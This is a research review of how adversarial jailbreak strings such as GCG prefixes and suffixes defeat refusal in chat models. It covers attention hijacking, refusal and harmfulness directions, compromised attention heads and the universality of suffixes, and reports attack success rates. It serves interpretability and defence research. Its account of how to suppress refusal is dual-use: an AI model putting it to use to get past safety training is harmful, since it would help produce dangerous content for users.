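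Independently optimised attacks also converged on a small set of neurons in the feed-forward blocks, and the researchers could interpret what these neurons respond to. Readable text based on those interpretations also fooled other safety classifiers roughly ten times larger. This is the best evidence from these experiments that the string carries content, because readable text and a GCG string look nothing alike but activate the same features.

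The result may not extend to chat models. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that safety classifiers often rely too heavily on keywords that happened to appear with a label in their training data. Against such a classifier, an adversarial string may only have to activate a few of these cues. A chat model also has to represent the request well enough to answer it, and its refusals may depend less on individual words.

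The second stage would also have to work differently, because tokens in a BERT-style model can attend to later ones. A suffix can therefore alter the vectors of the request, which it cannot do in a chat model.

### How content can attract attention

The circuit suggests that the study's findings are compatible with earlier work on attention hijacking, although the study contrasts the two. Attention carries the signal out of the suffix through the keys at the suffix's positions, and keys help determine how much attention a token receives.

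Suppose that the token at position $j$ has the vector $x_j$, that a head turns this into a key with the matrix $W$, and that the token at position $i$ has the query $q_i$. Leaving out the rescaling steps, the attention score is $q_i \cdot (W x_j)$. If an early feed-forward block recognises something in token $j$ and adds $m$ units of a feature $f$ to its vector, the score becomes

$$s'_{ij} = q_i \cdot (W x_j) + m\, q_i \cdot (W f)$$

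With invented values of $m = 2$ and $q_i \cdot (W f) = 2$, the score rises by 4, which multiplies the token's weight relative to the others by about 55. What the model reads in a token at an early layer can determine how much attention the token attracts at a later one, so a string could hijack attention because of its content.

The same token can both attract attention and carry information. Attention sinks often form on punctuation, and *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-2 could still answer questions when the experimenters kept only the vectors of full stops and question marks in its later layers and set the rest to zero. By those layers, these vectors already contained what the model needed from the rest of the text. Other models relied on punctuation much less. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient at only three layers, and never both sufficient and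 necessary.

### Which results need meaning

Attention alone cannot explain why "Irish" can replace "Ireland", or how a model answers questions about an invented entity from a scrambled passage, because the output depends on which words are there. Explaining how readable text fooled the safety classifiers also seems to require considering its content. None of these results comes from a jailbreak of a chat model.

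In chat models, tokens that merely attract attention could explain most of the evidence from actual jailbreaks. The high dominance scores that Ben-Tov and colleagues measured would be the same whether or not the suffix meant anything. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* found that amplifying the sinks makes attacks more successful, which doesn't require a meaningful suffix either. But it also found that the sinks' output lowers the refusal signal, so it matters what the tokens contribute once the model attends to them. That contribution might match something ordinary text can express, or it might suppress refusal in a way that no readable phrase would.

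Repeating the replacement experiments on jailbreak suffixes would help settle this. Researchers could replace a suffix token with one that has a similar meaning but attracts less attention, or with one that attracts as much attention but means something else. If only the second replacement preserved the jailbreak, the jailbreak would not need the original token's meaning.

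## Does it matter whether the string comes before or after the request?

An adversarial prefix can affect parts of the model's computation that a suffix cannot, because a token can attend only to earlier tokens.

For example, if a user writes "I am in a canoe" before asking "Where is the bank?", the model's vector for "bank" can represent a riverbank. If the sentence about the canoe comes after the question, the model computes the vector for "bank" without it, and only the vectors for later tokens can combine information from both.

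### What each position can reach

Let $x_j^{(l)}$ be the vector of token $j$ after layer $l$. Before the first layer, this vector depends only on the token and its position. Each layer then computes $x_j^{(l)}$ from

$$x_1^{(l-1)}, \; x_2^{(l-1)}, \; \dots, \; x_j^{(l-1)}$$

and none of these belongs to a later token. Adding text after position $j$ therefore changes nothing at $j$ in the first layer. The second layer then receives the same inputs at $j$ as before, and so does every layer after it.

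The vectors at the request's tokens are identical with and without a suffix. Arditi pointed this out in an online comment in 2024, adding that the refusal signal stays strong at those tokens even when the suffix weakens it at the final template tokens. He concluded that the suffix seems to stop the signal from passing from the request to the template.

A prefix might weaken the signal at its source, because every token of the request can attend to it. It has two main routes to the first word of the answer:

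- **Directly:** the final template tokens attend to the prefix.
- **Through the request:** the request's tokens attend to the prefix, which changes their vectors, and the final template tokens then attend to the changed request.

The request, however, cannot affect the prefix. If a prefix took nearly all of the template tokens' attention, those tokens would receive almost no information about the request. A suffix that took as much attention could still pass some of that information to them.

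| | Prefix | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Can change the vectors at the request's tokens | Yes | No |
| Has vectors that can depend on the request | No | Yes |
| Can influence the final template tokens directly | Yes | Yes |
| Can influence the answer's tokens directly | Yes | Yes |

A response prefill also comes after the request, so it cannot change the request's vectors. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that probes detected harm in prefilled prompts about as strongly as in prompts that the model refused.

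The difference could matter for detecting attacks. Arditi suggested looking for the refusal direction at many positions in the prompt, since a suffix cannot remove it from the request's tokens, although a prefix might.

### How a prefix changes the request

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived what a prefix can do within a single attention layer. Suppose that an attention head at token $i$ gives the prefix a share $\lambda_i$ of its attention. Its output changes from $t_i$ to

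$$t'_i = (1 - \lambda_i)\, t_i + \lambda_i\, p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the weighted average of the prefix's transformed vectors. The prefix reduces the head's attention to all the other tokens by the same proportion. If the head attended twice as much to one word of the request as to another, it still does.

In an invented example, the head's output at the last word of a request is $(0, 4)$, and later layers use the second number to build the refusal signal. If a prefix with an average vector of $(6, 0)$ takes a quarter of the attention, the output becomes $(1.5, 3)$. The second number has fallen by a quarter, and the first, which is unrelated to refusal, has risen from 0 to 1.5.

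This limit on the attention pattern holds only if the layer's other inputs stay the same. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that prefixes at lower layers change the queries, keys and values in higher ones. In the example, the next layer computes its attention scores from an altered vector, so it can divide its attention among the request's words differently. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that trained prefixes can change attention patterns significantly in practice, and that longer prefixes change them more.

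Those prefixes are vectors that researchers train for a task, often separately at every layer. An attacker who can only choose tokens has much less freedom, but may not need as much. Petrov and colleagues trained a small model to sort numbers in ascending order and found that a prefix could not make it sort them in descending order, although fine-tuning the whole model could. They conclude that prefixes can bring out skills a model already has but may be unable to teach it new ones. A jailbreak needs only an existing skill, because the model could already answer many harmful requests before safety training.

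*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) compared the two positions on a harmless task, turning restaurant data into sentences with GPT-2 Medium. Trained vectors placed before the data scored 69.7 on BLEU's 100-point scale, while vectors placed between the data and the output scored 67.9 at best. The paper's explanation is that only vectors placed before the data can change how the model represents it. The gap is small, though, so changing that representation added little on this task.

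### The same search in both positions

Eddoubi and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and used GCG to optimise strings for each position on five open chat models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success. The researchers also tried each finished string in the other position. The columns headed "either" give the share of requests on which the string worked in at least one position.

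| Model | Prefix in front | Prefix string, either | Suffix behind | Suffix string, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Neither position was better on every model. With only 100 requests, some of the differences could easily be due to chance, and only the one on Mistral is clear. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 5-point gap on Llama 2 is less than one standard error, the 15-point advantage for prefixes on Qwen is about two standard errors, and the 23-point advantage for suffixes on Mistral is more than four.

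The "either" columns allow two attempts, so their values cannot be lower than those in the other columns. They show how often moving a string turned a failure into a success. On Qwen and Llama, this happened for one request with each kind of string. On Vicuna, the prefix strings failed on 17 requests when placed before the request, but worked on 16 of those when placed after it. The columns don't show how often a string that worked in its original position would also have worked in the other, so they don't establish whether strings generally work in both positions.

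Vicuna's results were also unusual when the researchers attacked it with strings optimised on the other four models. Prefixes succeeded on 48% to 54% of requests, but suffixes on only 15% to 25%. When the researchers also tried the suffixes in front of the request, their success rose by 36 to 49 percentage points. So strings in front of the request worked fairly often on Vicuna, even if they had been optimised for another model and another position.

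Perhaps almost any strange text before a request weakens Vicuna's refusals. The study did not test this with random prefixes of the same length. The pattern is not general, because prefixes had no consistent advantage over suffixes when the researchers attacked Mistral with strings from other models.

In one of the published transcripts, the model refused when a string optimised as a suffix followed the request. When the same string came first, the model asked what a garbled part of it meant, treated the rest as formatting instructions and began to comply. This is one example, but the model seems more likely to have interpreted the string as content than to have merely lost track of the request.

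### Why attention can stay on the request

Eddoubi and colleagues found that in successful suffix attacks, later layers attended more to the suffix, as earlier work had reported. In successful prefix attacks, most layers attended mainly to the request, and only the earlier layers attended more to the prefix. They report the same trend in all five models.

This is evidence against the idea that every adversarial string works by drawing most of the model's attention to itself. It is weaker evidence against the hijacking that Ben-Tov and colleagues found in suffixes, because the two studies measured different things. For a set of tokens $S$, which could be the request or the string, Eddoubi and colleagues calculated

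$$s_S = \frac{1}{|S|\,|O|} \sum_{i \in O} \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}$$

where $O$ is the set of answer tokens and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from answer token $i$ to prompt token $j$ in a given layer. It is the average weight that an answer token gives to one token of $S$.

The score therefore depends on the number of tokens in $S$. If a request of 10 tokens gets 30% of the attention and a string of 20 tokens gets 40%, their scores are 0.03 and 0.02, so the request seems to dominate even though the string gets more attention in total. Ben-Tov and colleagues use a dominance score that adds up the contributions of all the tokens and includes the vectors that attention moves as well as the attention weights.

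The studies also measured attention from different tokens. Eddoubi and colleagues measured it from the answer tokens. GCG optimises the string so that the answer opens by repeating the request, and a model repeating a request would naturally attend to it. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured attention from the last template token, just before the answer begins. A prefix could dominate at that token but receive little attention from the answer tokens.

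These differences do not explain why prefixes and suffixes gave different results in Eddoubi and colleagues' study, which used the same score for both. Distance might explain part of the gap. A suffix is closer to the answer than the request is, and a prefix is farther away, so any suffix would have an advantage if the model tends to attend to nearby text. Measuring ordinary text in both positions would show how much of the difference comes from distance and how much from the string.

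The score also leaves out attention from the request to the prefix, so it misses any effect the prefix has through the request. That effect could be large. In the earlier example of a head that helps to write the refusal signal, two suffix tokens took most of the head's attention and cut the request's contribution from 1.83 units to 0.18.

Suppose instead that a prefix takes only 10% of the attention, leaving the request with about 82%. In earlier layers, the prefix has changed the request's vectors so that they would contribute 0.3 units at full attention, down from 2. The request contributes about 0.25 units, nearly as little as it did under the suffix, even though the head still attends mostly to it.

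If real prefixes work like this, the refusal-signal view could explain both kinds of jailbreak. A suffix would interfere with the signal's transfer, and a prefix would weaken the signal before the transfer. But the attention results are also compatible with a prefix that acts directly on the template tokens.

### Tests that would separate the two routes

No published study appears to have used knockout, dominance scores or refusal readings to find out how optimised prefixes work. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) tested a defence against both prefixes and suffixes but counted a success in either position as a success for the attack, so its results do not distinguish between the two positions. Eddoubi and colleagues propose supplementing attention measurements with refusal directions but did not do so. How prefixes work is therefore less well established than how suffixes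 work, which researchers have studied with both measurements and interventions.

Attention knockout could test each route. An experimenter would take successful prefix attacks and run each one under four conditions:

| | Template and answer tokens can attend to the prefix | Template and answer tokens cannot attend to the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| **Request tokens can attend to the prefix** | The full attack | The route through the request alone |
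| **Request tokens cannot attend to the prefix** | The direct route alone | Neither route |

All four conditions are necessary because either route might be enough by itself. The attack would then still work with one route blocked, and an experimenter who never blocked both together could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Knockout would be easier to interpret for prefixes than for suffixes, at least for the route through the request. If the request's tokens cannot attend to the prefix in any layer, their vectors are the same as they would be without it, apart from any effect of their shifted positions. Knockout therefore restores the original request rather than creating an unusual new state.

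Blocking the direct route from the prefix to the final template tokens still shifts the prefix's attention weight to the request, so a failed attack would be hard to interpret. If the attack succeeded, the change in the request's vectors must have been enough to cause compliance, because the final template tokens would be attending to the request at full strength with no access to the prefix.

Activation patching could check this by copying the request's vectors from the attacked prompt into a prompt with no prefix. If the model complied, the altered vectors alone would be enough to make the attack work. Copying the original vectors into the attacked prompt would test whether the attack needs the alteration. Random prefixes of the same length should be tested the same way, because any text before the request will change its vectors somewhat.

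Dominance scores at the last template token would show whether optimised prefixes contribute more there than ordinary ones do. A high score would support direct hijacking, and a low score would count against it. But a low score would not show that the prefix had changed the request in a way that matters, because the score attributes everything from the request's positions to the request, including changes the prefix caused.

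Measuring activations at the request's last token could help identify those changes. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction, separate from the refusal direction at the last template token. They tested GCG suffixes and two kinds of readable jailbreak, but not optimised prefixes. The instruction's last token is part of the suffix in a suffix attack, but part of the request itself in a prefix attack.

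If an optimised prefix lowered the harmfulness reading at that token much more than a random prefix did, it would probably be changing how the model represents the request. If the reading stayed high and the refusal signal fell only at the template tokens, the prefix's effect would look more like a suffix's. Even then, the prefix might have changed some other property of the request that the final template tokens need in order to produce a refusal, so the knockout and patching tests would be needed as well.

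## Does the model still recognise the request as harmful when it complies?

Two early findings seemed to conflict. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's internal representation of harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that an adversarial suffix lowered the refusal signal to about the level of a harmless request. They had derived that signal by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so the drop seemed to show that the suffix had led the model to treat the request as harmless.

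The answer matters for explaining what has gone wrong. A model that mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one fails to recognise the harm, while a model that still represents the harm but answers anyway fails to turn recognition into refusal. ("Recognise" here means only that the model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, ideally in a way the model can use when someone asks it about harm.)

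A suffix leaves the vectors at the request's tokens unchanged, so they still contain the same information about harm. Researchers don't yet know how much of that information reaches the later tokens, which determine how the model answers.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues offered a way to reconcile the two findings. They examined Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token. Both tokens can attend to the whole message.

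Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so most requests don't help distinguish harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied the exceptions, which were harmful requests that a model answered without a jailbreak and harmless requests that it refused. For example, Llama 3 refused to give the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company", presumably because of the word "sever".

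At each layer they averaged the vectors of refused harmful requests to get $\mu_H$ and those of accepted harmless requests to get $\mu_A$. They then scored each exception's vector $h$ by which average it resembled more:

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_H) - \cos(h, \mu_A)$$

Suppose that a harmful request which the model answers has cosines of 0.8 and 0.5 with the two averages at the end of the instruction. Its score there is 0.3, so it resembles the refused harmful requests. If the cosines at the last template token are 0.4 and 0.7, its score there is −0.3, and it resembles the accepted harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the real averages showed the same reversal:

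| | End of the instruction | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The activations at the end of the instruction seem to reflect mainly whether the request is harmful, while those at the last template token seem to reflect mainly what the model is about to do. Arditi and colleagues measured activations at the last template token. If this distinction holds, their result would show that the suffix made the model ready to comply, but not that the model represented the request as harmless.

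In Llama 2, many, but not all, of the harmful requests that the model answered had a positive harmfulness score. The answered requests came largely from a different test set than the refused ones, because the models refused almost everything in the two sets that supplied the refused requests. This difference would probably make the two groups look less alike, so it is unlikely to explain why they looked alike at the end of the instruction.

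### Refusals without the template tokens

If refusal takes shape mainly in the template tokens, leaving them out should weaken it. Zhao and colleagues gave the models harmful requests from AdvBench with and without the final template tokens and measured how often they refused:

| Model | With final template tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
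| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

All three models refused less often, and Llama 3's refusals fell by nearly two-fifths. But each model still refused more than half of the requests, so models can refuse without these tokens. Leaving the tokens out also makes the input format differ from the one used in chat training, which might weaken refusals regardless of what the tokens normally do.

The figures come from matching refusal phrases, so some responses counted as lost refusals may not be harmful. When the template tokens were left out of a request for a tutorial on manipulating people, Llama 2 started an article about stage magicians. The response contains no refusal, but it isn't the requested tutorial either.

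### The harmfulness direction

Zhao and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction with the same subtraction of averages used for the refusal direction, but at the end of the instruction. On Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. For comparison, the average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.57 for new instructions that the model refused and −0.14 for those it accepted.

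Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. This would make sense if harmfulness contributes to refusal but is not always enough to trigger it.

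The separation between the two directions also varies by layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared them at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found them most similar around layer 12 and most distinct in layers 20 to 28. A cosine similarity averaged over layers doesn't show this variation, and an experimenter working in the middle layers may not be able to change one direction without changing the other.

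A low cosine similarity between the two directions does not prove that they represent different things, because a model could store the same information differently at the end of the instruction and at the template tokens. To show that the directions differ in meaning, an experimenter needs a task in which they lead to different behaviour.

### The reply-inversion test

In an ordinary conversation, raising the model's estimate of harm and pushing it directly towards refusal both make it refuse. Zhao and colleagues separated the two effects by asking the model, after the request, whether the prompt could cause harm. They told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

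With this question in place, a model that regards the request as harmful should give the agreeable-sounding answer. A model that has merely become more inclined to refuse should say "No". For a harmless request, the results on Qwen2 were broadly these:

| Direction added | Ordinary request | Request followed by the question |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | More refusals | More answers of "Certainly" |
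| Refusal | More refusals | The answer generally stays "No" |

Zhao and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. When they subtracted the harmfulness direction from harmful requests, Qwen2 began to answer "No", as if the requests were harmless. Subtracting the refusal direction did not have this effect. They found similar results on Llama 3 and with differently worded questions.

However, the harmfulness direction was added only to the tokens before the question, while the refusal direction was added to the whole input, including the template tokens. At the template tokens, the refusal direction acts close to the choice of the first word, and "No" is itself a kind of refusal. Adding it could therefore produce a "No" however harmful the model judged the request to be, and we could not tell from the test whether that judgment had changed as well.

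The paper's appendix supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal more directly than the main experiment does, because it compares directions added at the same place. Adding the refusal direction to the instruction alone had almost no effect on Qwen2's answer. Another test took directions from several neighbouring tokens and added each one before the question. The direction from the end of the instruction was the most effective at making Qwen2 and Llama 3 judge harmless requests harmful.

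Deng and colleagues adapted this test for the classification experiment in which Llama 2, unlike Qwen 2.5, relied on its safety heads to identify harmful requests. So some of the components that help Llama 2 refuse also help it recognise harmful requests, even if the directions are nearly at right angles.

The harmfulness direction also differs between categories of harm. Zhao and colleagues derived one for each category in Qwen2. The direction for hateful and violent requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, while the corresponding refusal directions had an average of 0.89. Subtracting the category's own harmfulness direction made Qwen2 classify every hateful or violent test request as harmless. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of these requests, and subtracting an average over all categories did so for 52%.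 A request could therefore score low on one general harmfulness direction even though the model still represents its particular kind of harm.

### What the readings show under a suffix

Zhao and colleagues then applied their scores, averaged over layers, to three kinds of successful jailbreak: GCG suffixes, role-play scripts, and persuasive rewrites of the request. The suffixes and scripts generally made the refusal score negative, but the harmfulness score often stayed high. The persuasive rewrites sometimes made the harmfulness score negative too.

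If a positive harmfulness score counts as recognition, the models recognised 91% to 100% of the successful suffix attacks as harmful, but only 42% to 75% of the successful persuasion attacks. Recognition of the role-play scripts varied by model, at 100% for both Llama models and 53.5% for Qwen2.

How informative the suffix result is depends on where the instruction is taken to end once the attacker has added a suffix. No suffix could change a score measured at the last word of the original request, because that word comes before the suffix. Zhao and colleagues define the position as the last token of the user's instruction, just before the template tokens. In a suffix attack, that would be the last token of the suffix, although they don't say so explicitly. If so, the result is informative, because the representation at that token can reflect both the request and the entire suffix.

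The attention view also faces a difficulty if the end of the suffix still carries strong information about harm, because template tokens that attend mostly to the suffix could pick it up there. Drawing attention away from the request would then not be enough to keep that information out of the template tokens. It might still not reach them if the attention heads attend to other suffix tokens or don't copy the part of the vector that represents harm. Nobody appears to have traced whether the information moves from the end of a GCG suffix to the template.

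A positive score doesn't always indicate harm. On a set of real chat messages, the Llama 2 version of the score correctly classified only 35.3% of the safe ones, compared with about 80% for Qwen2 and 84% for Llama 3. The 100% result for suffixes on Llama 2 is therefore weaker evidence that the model recognises harm. Harmless requests followed by the same suffixes would be a good control, because they would show whether the unreadable tokens alone raise the score.

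*From Stories to Features* (2026) found that GCG suffixes move safety-related features at the last template token towards their opposites before the model generates anything. In Qwen3 8B, one of the three largest shifts was in a feature associated with fulfilling requests written in cipher. These results are consistent with a change in what the model is about to do, but they cannot show whether the harmfulness information at earlier tokens survived, because the study compared activations only at the last template token.

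A model can also keep the harmfulness signal when fine-tuning, rather than adversarial text, makes it comply. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, yet the harmfulness score for those requests hardly changed.

### Why persuasion gives a different result

Persuasion attacks rewrite the request, so later tokens cannot attend to the original wording as they can when a suffix is added. Part of the contrast between the two attacks therefore comes from how they alter the prompt, and might appear even if the model assessed harm in the same way under both.

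The rewritten request may also be less harmful than the original. Asking about a crime in order to prevent it is, at least on the surface, a different request, so a lower harmfulness score could be reasonable. A persuasion attack that gets a detailed harmful answer is much clearer evidence that the model failed to recognise harm than one that gets general advice on prevention.

The harmfulness score can distinguish between two ways a jailbreak can succeed, but it does not show whether a low score is an error.

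### Compromised heads and robust heads

If the model still registers harm during an attack, some of its components should continue to respond much as they do to a plain harmful request. In the study that found attacks weakening only some attention heads' contribution to refusal, Yin and colleagues counted the heads of each kind:

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads examined | 416 | 480 |
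| Heads that separated harmful from harmless requests | 118 | 82 |
| Of these, little changed by attack | 80 | 43 |
| Contribution fell under attack | 21 | 20 |
| Contribution rose under attack | 17 | 19 |

Yin and colleagues call the heads whose contribution fell "adversarially compromised" and those whose contribution rose "safety-aligned". The compromised heads are mostly in layers 0 to 3, and the safety-aligned heads are mostly in layers 5 to 12. The researchers conclude that attacks bypass the model's representations of harm without erasing them.

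Their measurements don't fully support the claim about harm. They call the surviving signals "robust harmful features", but they measured them along the refusal direction, at the end of the prompt. Under Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harm and refusal, this is a signal about refusing, and a head could keep contributing to it without representing harm itself.

The safety-aligned heads are also weak evidence that anything survived the attack, because Yin and colleagues selected them for their increased contribution under attack. Some heads will meet that criterion whenever contributions change in both directions. The 80 and 43 heads that changed little are more relevant, although Yin and colleagues used the same measurements to define that group.

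The original request contributed about equally to the activity of both groups of heads. The groups differed in their response to the attack's own text, which had a median contribution of about −1.5 in the compromised heads and +1.5 in the safety-aligned heads, in units of the normal variation on harmless requests. The safety-aligned heads were therefore responding largely to the attack. They may have been reacting to a suspicious role-play or a strange string, which is different from recognising that the request is harmful.

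Overall activity in the middle layers fell under attack. In Llama 2, the average absolute activation was 0.397 for plain harmful requests and 0.222 under attack, a drop of 44%. In Llama 3, it fell from 0.0086 to 0.0062, a drop of 28%. When Yin and colleagues then suppressed the safety-aligned heads, activation fell by a further 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3, so these heads account for some, but far from all, of the remaining activity.

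The causal evidence is stronger for the compromised heads. When Yin and colleagues suppressed eight of them without any attack, Llama 2 complied with 81.6% of harmful requests and Llama 3 with 95.0%. When they suppressed about 20 random heads instead, the rates were only 10.2% for Llama 2 and 4.0% for Llama 3. The answers in their published examples stayed coherent, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the compliance.

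Real attacks may not depend on this route, though. Yin and colleagues artificially pushed the heads' outputs against refusal, at a strength they chose because weaker pushes did little and stronger ones made the output unstable. Testing whether attacks need this route would require restoring the compromised heads during a successful attack and seeing whether the model refused.

These results are also limited evidence about adversarial strings in particular, because only some of the 378 pairs for Llama 2 and the 176 for Llama 3 came from GCG, and the rest came from other attacks.

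Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, report that removing up to 20 safety heads reduced the number of refusals by at most one in each of three models. However, they selected heads that attend strongly to the developer's instructions, whereas Yin and colleagues selected heads by their contribution to refusal.

### Separating harm features from refusal features

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) measured harm and refusal separately in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the few autoencoder features that lay closest to the refusal direction and had the most effect on the model's first word.

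They repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and the researchers treated these as refusal features. They treated the rest, which appeared in only some categories, as harm features. Changing the shared features led to more jailbreaks than changing the category-specific ones, even within the category the specific ones came from.

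The harm features help to switch on the refusal features. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features, the activation of the refusal features at the final template tokens fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random features, even 100 times as many, reduced this activation by only 5% and 19%. An attack could therefore interfere with refusal by suppressing either set.

To see where attacks break it, they took harmful requests that someone had reworded to sound innocent and compared them with plainly harmful versions of the same requests that the models refused. The table shows how much lower the activations were with the innocent wording:

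| Model and outcome | Refusal features | Harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, attack succeeded | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 2B, attack failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, attack succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, attack failed | 10% | 5% |

In both models, refusal-feature activation fell much further when the attack succeeded than when it failed. Llama kept about 90% of its harm-feature activation while complying, which fits the idea that it still recognises the request as harmful. Gemma lost about half, so its successful jailbreaks seem to involve some loss of recognition as well.

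Even that interpretation of Gemma is uncertain, because the large drop came mainly from the final chat tokens, where features may influence refusal directly, whatever subject they are associated with. Yeo and colleagues also started from features close to the refusal direction, so they would have missed any representation of harm at right angles to it. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction.

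These results come from rewording, so they may not carry over to GCG strings. Yeo and colleagues found GCG ineffective on both of their models and instead tested readable suffixes, such as phrases that present the request as fiction. These suffixes lowered the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. Ben-Tov and colleagues had found many working GCG suffixes for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so the same measurements should be possible on unreadable strings.

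In one Gemma example, a single word of the suffix caused most of the drop in the refusal features, and suppressing the harm features after that word made little further difference. Yeo and colleagues take this as a sign that the word affects the refusal features in much the same way as the harm features do. But the refusal features may already have been too weak to fall much further, which would produce the same result.

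### Recognition while the model is answering

A model that does not recognise a request as harmful might still recognise its own answer as harmful. Chua and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with three kinds of readable attack. They left out gradient-based attacks such as GCG, saying that Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them.

Before the answer began, the attacks affected the harmfulness and refusal directions differently. A role-play persona suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active. Requests rewritten by another model suppressed the harmfulness direction, but the refusal direction was still active. Requests disguised as programming tasks suppressed both.

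The rewritten requests are hard to reconcile with the refusal-signal view, because the attacks succeeded even though the refusal direction was active before the first word of the response. However, this was measured at layer 27 of 32, and earlier layers may matter more for the decision. A model may also need both signals to refuse reliably, but Chua and colleagues did not run an intervention to test this.

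They then averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer. They derived a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful continuations with benign ones, and a refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful continuations. During successful persona and rewriting attacks, both signals were about as strong as in ordinary harmful answers. With the programming disguise, both were weaker but still distinguishable from those in harmless answers.

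Chua and colleagues conclude that the model knows what it is producing, and that the refusal signal comes too late to change the answer. The first claim needs some care, because the harmful text is already part of the input by this stage. The direction comes from examples of such text, so it would probably respond to any harmful passage in the answer, whoever wrote it. A strong reading therefore shows that the model can tell harmful text from harmless text once the text is there, but not that it had registered the harm when it produced the first word.

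The claim about timing fits the evidence on shallow safety training, but activations alone cannot show that the model complies because the refusal signal comes too late. Researchers could test this by strengthening the signal at different points in the answer and recording when the model stops.

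## Why do some strings work on many requests and many models?

Some adversarial strings work only on the request an attacker optimised them for, while others work on hundreds of requests not used in the search. A good explanation of these jailbreaks should predict which strings will generalise.

A string can be universal, meaning that it works on many different requests in one model, without transferring to other models. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found poor and inconsistent transfer among 13 open models, even though most strings optimised on models without preference training also worked on new unsafe requests from five domains. The paper's description of preference-trained models as extremely hard to jailbreak, even with strings optimised directly on them, now looks too strong. Later GCG attacks succeeded on more than a third of requests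 against Llama 2 7B Chat, whose training included human preferences.

### How widely one string works

Ben-Tov and colleagues optimised each suffix for a single request, without trying to make it work on others, then tested it on all 741 requests in their collection. On Gemma 2 2B, most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests (about 15), and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

Universality also depends on the model. In a smaller comparison, ordinary GCG suffixes worked on an average of 35% of requests in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 11% in Gemma 2 2B and 2% in Llama 3.1 8B.

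### Hijacking strength

If suffixes work by hijacking attention, the more universal ones should hijack more strongly. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this with the dominance score, the suffix's share of the attention output at the last template token. They added each suffix to $n$ different harmful requests and averaged its scores $D_i^{(l)}$ at layer $l$:

$$H^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i^{(l)}$$

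They call this average the suffix's hijacking strength. They compared it with universality using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B (350 suffixes) and 0.62 at layer 21 of Qwen 2.5 1.5B (100 suffixes). In Gemma, dominance in the first and last layers did not correlate with universality.

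Hijacking strength accounts for about 30% of the variation in the universality rankings on Gemma and 38% on Qwen, based on the squared coefficients. That is a lot for a single measurement, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

Measuring hijacking strength takes only one pass through each prompt, before the model generates any of its answer, so the answer can't have influenced the measurement. To test whether hijacking strength just reflects that the model is about to comply, the researchers repeated the comparison using only prompts that the model went on to refuse. Suffixes that worked on more of the other requests still hijacked attention more strongly. Even a single request was enough to show the trend.

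The published confidence interval for the correlation in Gemma (0.47 to 0.62) is probably too narrow, because many of the suffixes came from intermediate steps of the same searches and so are not independent. Hijacking also grows during a search, so if finished suffixes work on more requests than unfinished ones, part of the correlation may reflect how far each search had progressed.

Damping the hijacking weakens attacks, but this earlier finding doesn't show that differences in hijacking cause the differences in universality. All the suffixes might need some hijacking to work, while something else determines how widely each one works.

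### Three measurements of a request and a suffix

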